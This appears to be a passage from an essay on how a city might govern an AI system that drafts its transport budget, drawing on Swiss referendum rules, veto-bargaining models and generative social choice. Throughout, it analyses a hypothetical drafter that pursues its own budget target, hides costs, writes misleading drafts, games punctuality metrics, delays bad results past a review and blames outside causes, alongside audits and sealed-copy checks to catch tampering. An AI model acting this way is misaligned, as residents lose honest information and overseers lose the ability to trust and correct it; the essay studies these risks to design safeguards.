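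A *direct* counter-proposal goes on the same ballot as the initiative. Under the Swiss *Federal Act on Political Rights*, voters answer three questions: whether they prefer the initiative to current law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to current law, and which of the two should take effect if both pass. This third, tie-break question counts only if each proposal wins a majority on its own. If the people prefer one and the cantons the other, each proposal's percentages of the popular vote and of the cantons' votes are added together under the Swiss constitution (1999), and the higher total wins. A proposal with 52 per cent of the people and 45 per cent of the cantons would lose by 97 to 103.

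Until 1987, Swiss voters could not approve both an initiative and the counter-proposal to it. Suppose 30 per cent of voters like the initiative best, 35 per cent the counter-proposal and 35 per cent current law. If each voter can approve only one proposal, both fail, even though 65 per cent want a change. The present ballot avoids this by letting voters approve both, and a proposal passes only if a majority of those who answer prefer it to current law.

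Voters used this ballot on 8 March 2026 to decide how the constitution should protect cash. The initiative failed with 45.61 per cent, while the counter-proposal passed with 73.39 per cent, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026). The counter-proposal also won 62 per cent in the tie-break, which was not needed, according to Blick's *Votation sur l'argent liquide* (2026). The campaigners still got a constitutional guarantee of cash, although their initiative failed. The guarantee may not change much, since one politician who supported the counter-proposal said that neither text would have had much practical effect.

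An *indirect* counter-proposal is an ordinary law. On the same day, 54.26 per cent of voters approved a law to tax married people individually. The government had proposed it in response to an initiative by the women's section of the liberal party.

If the city copied this system, its AI would probably write the counter-proposals. The right to reply would give the AI back some of the power it had lost to citizens' drafts. With a default of 10, a reply just below 80 can beat an initiative for 20, while an initiative for 45 limits the reply to just below 55. The taxpayers' association can no longer win with 36, because the AI would reply with a proposal just below 64. The association's best proposal is now 50, which makes a campaign less worthwhile. If a campaign costs 15, the AI can again get 65 instead of 57.5.

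### The case for a single drafter

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a legislature can benefit from giving up its right to amend a committee's bills. If other members can rewrite a bill, they can use what the committee has learned to pass the version they prefer. The committee then has less reason to do the work of studying a policy's effects or to report its findings honestly.

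A simplified example shows how a ban on amendments can help. Suppose the default budget and the median voter's ideal budget are both 50, and a careful study would produce the better timetable from the earlier example, worth 10 to every resident. The drafter cares only about the size of the budget and wants 56, and doing the study would be a loss equivalent to 3 for it. If residents can amend the draft, they will keep the timetable and cut the total to 50, so the drafter would gain nothing from the study and doesn't do it. If they can only accept or reject the draft, the drafter does the study and proposes 56. The drafter then gains 3 overall, and the median voter gains 4, because the timetable is worth 10 to her and she loses 6 on the total.

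But a drafter that wants 90 would propose 60, and she would gain nothing. Gilligan and Krehbiel's more general model likewise implies that a ban on amendments is worthwhile only when the committee's aims are fairly close to the majority's.

The argument seems weaker for an AI drafter than for a committee. The city can pay for computing time and order the study, and the system needs no reward. A company that invested its own money in a better system would need a return, but the city could pay it a fee instead of letting it influence the budget. The worry about honest reporting is harder to dismiss, because a drafter that expects residents to cut its budget has a reason to exaggerate what the buses need. Gilligan and Krehbiel found in 1989 that specialists with opposing aims can tell a legislature more than specialists who all lean the same way, which suggests a remedy other than a ban on amendments.

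### When there are too many drafts

Two drafts are manageable, but there may be hundreds if anyone with an AI system can submit one. Someone then has to decide which ones reach the final ballot. An official who picks the drafts at 80 and 90 as finalists from a hundred has as much influence as the ministry that gave its two systems those targets. More options also make majority cycles more likely when plans differ in several respects.

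Letting residents choose the finalists does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose their ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the drafts are at 30, 50 and 70, and each resident signs for the nearest one. The drafts at 30 and 70 get 40 per cent each and go to the final. The draft at 50 gets 20 per cent and drops out, although it would have beaten either of them with 60 per cent in a two-way vote.

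An opponent of the draft of 50 can make this worse by submitting similar drafts. If they add drafts of 45 and 55, support for 50 falls to 5 per cent, and 30 and 70 still reach the final. With an AI system, writing the extra drafts would take a few minutes. Drawing finalists by lot would not help, because submitting more drafts would raise the chance of having one drawn.

The city could ask residents to rank all the drafts and use the rankings to compare every pair. If the drafts differ along a single scale, the draft of 50 would win no matter how many imitations there were. But residents can't rank drafts they haven't read. Requiring more signatures would limit the number of drafts but raise the entry cost, c. In the earlier example, raising c from 15 to 25 would let a lone drafter ask for 75 instead of 65.

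Competition could expose misleading drafts, but it may also encourage them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A rival drafter would similarly have good reason to tell residents about the bus route closure on page 640. But it could also gain votes by inventing a closure, and El and Zou's models became somewhat more misleading when they learned to win votes.

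The three cases at the start assumed that residents could see which budget was closer to what they wanted. Lupia showed that if voters are uncertain about the options, a sole setter may be able to offer its own favourite policy, however far it is from the median voter's ideal point. Uncertainty also weakens competition between drafters. A drafter that moves from 60 to 55 wins no extra votes if residents can't tell the difference, and it may win more by improving its slogan. An independent office could describe every draft in the same format, with the total, the closures and the postponed repairs on the first page, so that moving closer to residents' wishes would win votes again.

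## Mandates, menus and later review of results

A city may want to keep a single AI drafter, perhaps because rival systems would make the same mistakes or because residents can't read more drafts. It can still change what the drafter aims for, how many options residents see, and what happens after a policy's results are known. It should first ask whether the veto is worth keeping.

### Does a well-meaning drafter make the veto pointless?

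A sceptic could say that the veto is useless whether or not the drafter seeks the public good. Residents have nothing to refuse from a drafter that does, and the setter model shows how far one that doesn't can move policy from what residents want before they would veto it.

But a drafter can mean well and still misjudge what people want. Suppose the default budget is 30 and the drafter proposes 50, believing that is the median voter's ideal point, when she really wants 35. She refuses, because 50 is 15 away from what she wants and the default is only 5 away. She rejects an honest mistake only if it is larger than the distance between the default and her ideal point. If she wanted 50 and the default were still 30, the drafter could propose 68 by mistake and she would approve it. With a default of 45, she would refuse anything above 55, so a default close to her ideal point limits honest mistakes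 as well as self-serving proposals.

The sceptic also assumes that the city knows which kind of drafter it has. Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 50, and the city sees a 90 per cent chance that the drafter will propose 50 and a 10 per cent chance that it will push for 90. Without a veto, the budget will on average be 4 away from what she wants. With a veto and a default of 30, the highest budget that a drafter pushing for 90 can get past her is 70, so the average falls to 2. Residents may also refuse good budgets by mistake, but the veto is still worth having if they refuse fewer than one in nine. With a default of 45, it is worth having if they refuse fewer than seven in nine.

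The veto also makes it less tempting to tamper with the drafter. A minister who secretly raises its target from 50 to 90 gets a policy of 70 if the default is 30, but only 55 if the default is 45. In the second case, she may decide that a gain of 5 isn't worth the risk of discovery.

Even a veto that nobody needs could express residents' equal standing, much as a surgeon asks for a patient's consent even when the operation is plainly good for her. The comparison is imperfect because an outvoted resident, unlike the patient, does not decide for herself. Such a veto could also do harm if it led residents to think they had more control than they do.

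### Stating the goals first

A *mandate* is an instruction that citizens adopt before drafting begins, and it can directly limit what the drafter proposes. Suppose residents' preferred budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a panel drawn by lot fixes the total budget at its own median. A panel of 25 would come within 10 of the residents' median about 69 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 96 per cent of the time. Without a mandate, a drafter that wanted 90 and faced a default of 30 would end up 20 away from the residents' median.

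A mandate can also give the drafter a goal to pursue instead of approval. A system required to shorten journeys gains nothing by adding a paragraph that pleases citizens but does nothing to shorten them, unless the paragraph helps the budget pass.

But someone has to interpret the goal. Suppose the mandate is to shorten the average journey. A new timetable makes the journey two minutes shorter for 9,500 passengers and twenty minutes longer for the other 500. The average journey becomes 0.9 minutes shorter, so the drafter has done what residents asked, although some of the 500 may lose their jobs or miss appointments. Residents could rule this out by limiting how much longer anyone's journey may become. Stating goals more precisely leaves the drafter less to interpret, but it requires residents to foresee more.

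According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, language models choosing between words with different social or political connotations favour those more common in their training data. If disabled residents use "access" in a mandate to mean a step-free tram, a drafter may take it to mean living near a stop. The paper also describes a study in which researchers fed a model's politically slanted text back to a model, and the text influenced later answers. A slanted summary of what residents said could influence a budget in the same way.

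Residents may also find it hard to separate their goals from their beliefs about how to achieve them. *Futarchy*, a proposal in which voters choose the goals and prediction markets choose the policies, depends on that separation. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about how settlers on another planet might redesign democracy, questions whether people's values and factual beliefs can be separated so cleanly. A resident who asks for fewer cars may want cleaner air, or may believe that cars cause most of the delays to her bus. If switching to electric cars would satisfy her, a drafter that tries only to reduce the number of cars has misunderstood her goal.

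### Checking drafts against the mandate

If the city publishes the drafter's objective as a scoring rule, anyone can use it to check a draft without understanding how the drafter reasoned. A university team that finds an affordable timetable with a higher score has shown that the drafter either missed it or was following another objective. If nobody finds a better plan, that is weaker evidence that the drafter followed the published objective, since it may be better at searching than everyone else.

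An auditor could also keep a sealed copy of the system from the day residents adopted the mandate. Each year she would run the copy and the working system several times on the same data. If the copy kept proposing about 50 and the working system about 70, someone would have to explain the difference. This test would expose a minister's secret change, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that both versions shared. Legitimate updates would also cause false alarms, so the city would need a public record of those updates.

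### How much a mandate hands over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five roles that citizens can have in decisions about AI: informing a decision, specifying it, making it binding, starting the process, and *metagovernance*, or deciding when and how to use such processes. Its Democracy Levels rank degrees of citizen power by how many of these roles an authority, such as an AI company, has given up. The examples below adapt the levels to the city.

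| Level | What the citizens' process does | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The ministry sets the drafter's goals |
| 1 | Advises | A panel suggests goals and the ministry interprets them |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which the authority may amend or veto under set rules | A panel writes the full objective and the ministry may reject it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The ministry has to use the panel's objective |
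| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | A new panel meets whenever fares rise by a tenth |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Citizens' bodies decide whether the AI should keep drafting |

The city's original scheme reverses level 2, because the AI writes the decision and citizens hold the veto. Only level 5 would let residents end the AI's role without waiting for the AI to propose it.

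Most real examples are at level 1. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. The company then removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to help train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues say this process could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would accept or reject principles. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only advise. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which counts as level 4. However, its broader policy opinions are only advice, and Meta did not design the board to be representative.

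Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level everywhere. If panel members are badly informed, a binding process commits the city to their mistakes. The ministry also has to be able to bind itself, because a promise to use the panel's objective means little if an official can still change the system's settings afterward.

### Letting the AI work out the mandate

*Democracy on Mars 3* also considers a much bolder arrangement, in which AI systems would talk with every citizen, learn what each one wants and write laws from the combined results. In a milder version, people would still sign bills and could veto especially flawed drafts. The essay claims that this would eliminate agenda-setting power.

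The claim seems too strong, because someone has to decide how the system combines people's wishes. The five residents in the opening example want budgets of 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200 million. A system that minimises their total distance from the budget proposes 120 million, one that minimises the sum of the squared distances proposes 130 million, and one that minimises the largest distance proposes 140 million. All three rules sound fair, and all three budgets pass against the default of 100 million. But 140 million is also the most that a drafter seeking a large budget could have got, so whoever chooses the rule can have as much power as the setter.

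The system would also misjudge what some people want. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that specially trained models correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions can improve the estimate of what a whole population wants while representing some citizens much worse than others. The thesis warns that collecting so much personal political information could create new risks of manipulation. An inferred mandate would save residents time, but they should be able to see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

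### Offering a menu

The city could keep one drafter and ask it for several budgets. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that even a selfish proposer may want to offer a set of options when it doesn't know the other side's ideal point. The other side then picks one or refuses them all.

In the earlier case, the default budget is 30, the drafter's target is 90, and the median voter's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. If the drafter may offer only one budget, it proposes 60. If it may offer every budget from 50 to 90, a median voter who wants between 40 and 50 chooses 50, and one who wants more chooses her ideal point.

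| What is on the ballot | Chance of refusal | Drafter's expected gain | Median voter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 only | 25% | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Any budget from 50 to 90 | 0% | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The menu leaves the drafter no worse off on average and greatly helps the median voter. A risk-averse drafter would prefer it too, because the median voter never refuses it.

How much choice the drafter offers depends on what it believes about the median voter's ideal budget. If she may want no increase at all, and lower ideal budgets are more likely than higher ones, the drafter does best by offering the whole range from 30 to 90. The median voter then usually gets her ideal budget. If higher ideal budgets are more likely and the drafter cares only about the average result, it offers 90 alone. In many ordinary intermediate cases, it sets a minimum and allows any budget from there up to 90.

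Under fairly general conditions, when this last kind of menu is the drafter's best choice, no median voter does worse than she would with a single proposal, even if she could first threaten a veto, and some do better. Other menus can leave a voter worse off. If the drafter offers only 50 and 90, a voter who wants 65 picks 50, though she might have preferred a single compromise of 60.

Kartik and colleagues also find that voters whose wishes are probably closer to the proposer's get less choice. This reverses a familiar result about experts, in which a boss gives more freedom to an employee who shares her aims. The boss wants to use what the employee knows, whereas the proposer offers a choice only because voters might refuse its proposal.

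That makes voluntary menus unreliable with an AI drafter. If the drafter learned from a survey whether the median voter's ideal point was above or below 50, it would go back to a single proposal of 70 or 50. Better prediction removes the drafter's reason to offer a choice, so the city would have to require a menu.

American criminal law has a similar requirement. Under the doctrine of lesser included offences, a jury may convict a defendant of a less serious crime contained in the one charged, such as manslaughter instead of murder, so a prosecutor can't always force a choice between murder and acquittal. In *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), the Supreme Court reasoned that jurors without a middle option are more likely to wrongly convict a defendant of a capital crime. The city could adopt a comparable rule, under which a draft of 70 would also put every total between 30 and 70 on the ballot, so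 that the median voter could get 50.

There is some evidence of voluntary menus in politics, though it is hard to interpret. In 2007 the US Congress passed an Iraq war funding bill that set a deadline for withdrawing troops, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. Congress then replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left him more freedom. Kartik and colleagues read this as a concession to his veto, but note that legislatures also give presidents discretion because the executive has expertise.

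### Padding the menu

A drafter that has to offer several budgets can add options that nobody wants. Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 50, the default is 30, and the drafter offers 70, 85 and 95. The median voter will accept only 70, which is the budget the drafter would have got with a single proposal.

Decoys may also change how people choose. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that one of two options could become more popular when a third, clearly worse than that one, was added. For example, a tram plan that costs 70 looks better beside a slightly worse tram plan that costs 75. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect often disappeared when people saw or experienced the options instead of comparing numbers. Ballots usually present budgets as numbers, so residents may be more vulnerable to decoys than shoppers are.

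The rule about intermediate totals would prevent the simplest kind of padding. But the drafter would still write the cheaper versions and could make the 50 option unattractive by cutting the night buses first. An independent office could ask each member of a panel which option they would choose, and reject menus on which only one option had real support.

### A slate for different groups

Menus can also start from what residents want instead of what the drafter would accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the Brexit referendum as an example of a menu that was too limited. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so an arrangement in between could not win, however popular it might have been.

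The method uses a language model to predict how well a statement represents a particular person's opinion and to write new statements for groups of people. Suppose 100 people contribute opinions and the city wants a slate of five statements. The process looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

If the model did both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy a condition called *balanced justified representation*. Each statement represents 20 people. Under this condition, no 20 people would all rate another possible statement at, say, 5 or higher while all being represented by statements they rate below 5.

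The project in which GPT-4 wrote statements about abortion policy used this method. The people who rated the five statements had not supplied the opinions behind them, which makes their high ratings more convincing. Only one of the 100 raters felt less than "well" represented. But each rating is for the statement matched to that person, so the ratings don't show that people liked the whole slate or agreed on a policy.

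*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows that a language model's errors weaken the guarantee by 2β + δ, where β is the largest error in its predicted ratings and δ is the most by which its new statements fall short of the best possible rating. If β and δ are both one point on a scale from 1 to 6, the guarantee weakens by three points, which leaves little of it. No method can guarantee more in the worst case, though the slates did much better in simulations.

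Boehmer and colleagues also limited the slate's total length, so that a group's share of the text would match its share of the people. They tried the method on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slate scored 3.54 out of 6 on average, against 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods. But a language model gave these scores, and no resident rated the slates.

For the city, a representative slate could remove much of the drafter's power to steer the outcome. If residents' ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a slate of five might contain 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and 50 would win a majority against each of the others. The method also gives some protection against decoys, since an option needs support from a large enough group to be included. The drafter shouldn't run the process itself, because it could then misreport what people would support.

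A slate helps small groups less. With five options, a group must make up about 20 per cent of residents to have a claim to one, and wheelchair users make up far less. A slate of 50 would lower this to 2 per cent, but residents would have to read ten times as many options. The city can also carry out only one budget, so a group may have its view on the slate and still lose the vote.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle, because a city that writes one budget a year can wait for a draft. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that writing statements for groups takes many calls to a language model, which is a problem for systems that have to answer users immediately.

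### Judging budgets by their results

Residents could not learn from any of these ballots whether the drafter had postponed tram repairs. To find out, the city could record the drafter's forecasts on the day of the vote and check them some years later. The drafter would have to state how many buses would run on time, how many trams would break down and what condition the bridges would be in, under both its budget and the default. An independent office would then publish the results.

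This remedy aims at the approval target. A drafter that hides a cost may still win the vote, but it has to forecast the breakdowns or be wrong about them later. The review needs consequences, such as a smaller fee for the company that runs the system or a lower score when the company trains it. If these are too weak, exaggeration still pays. Suppose each percentage point of punctuality that the drafter promises is worth g to it in votes. Later it loses w times the square of the gap between its promise and the result. It does best with:

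promise = expected result + g/(2w)

If the AI expects 85 per cent of buses to run on time and g is 2, it promises 87 per cent when w is 0.5 and 95 per cent when w is 0.1. The AI may also give less weight to a penalty three years away than to a vote this autumn, which has the same effect as a smaller w.

Governments already review transport projects this way, though without AI drafters. A 1982 French law requires that large projects be compared with their forecasts three to five years after they open. England's roads agency evaluates major schemes one and five years after opening. These reviews can improve later forecasts, but they don't by themselves take work away from a planner whose forecasts were wrong.

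The drafter can also game the results. It can improve punctuality figures for buses by adding ten minutes to every timetable, or by cancelling late buses so that they are not counted. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described similar behaviour in England's health service. When hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours, some kept patients in ambulances outside to delay the start of the clock. The city could make gaming harder by using several measures and keeping some secret until the review, but residents would then not know in advance everything that counts as success.

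A fixed review date also lets the drafter delay a policy's bad results until after the review. If the office checks the trams after three years, the drafter can postpone repairs so that the breakdowns start in the fourth. Drawing the date by lot would make this harder. Yearly inspections of track and bridges would also help, because rust appears well before a bridge closes.

Bad results don't prove that the budget was bad. Fuel prices may rise, and when a city picks the projects with the best forecasts, results tend to fall short even if the forecasts were honest. The city could sometimes make a fairer comparison by trying a new timetable in four districts chosen at random and keeping the old one in four others, but it can't do this with a bridge. *Democracy on Mars 3* suggests that AI systems could explain to voters why results differed from forecasts, but an AI that had drafted the budget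 would have a strong incentive to blame fuel prices rather than its own mistakes.

The city also has to decide what happens to a budget that fails its review. If the budget lapsed, residents would face the bad default that makes a drafter powerful, so it would be safer to let citizens reopen the mandate while services continued. And a review can't help residents who got what the drafter promised but never wanted it. With a budget of 70, every tram may run on time even though the median voter would have preferred to spend 50.
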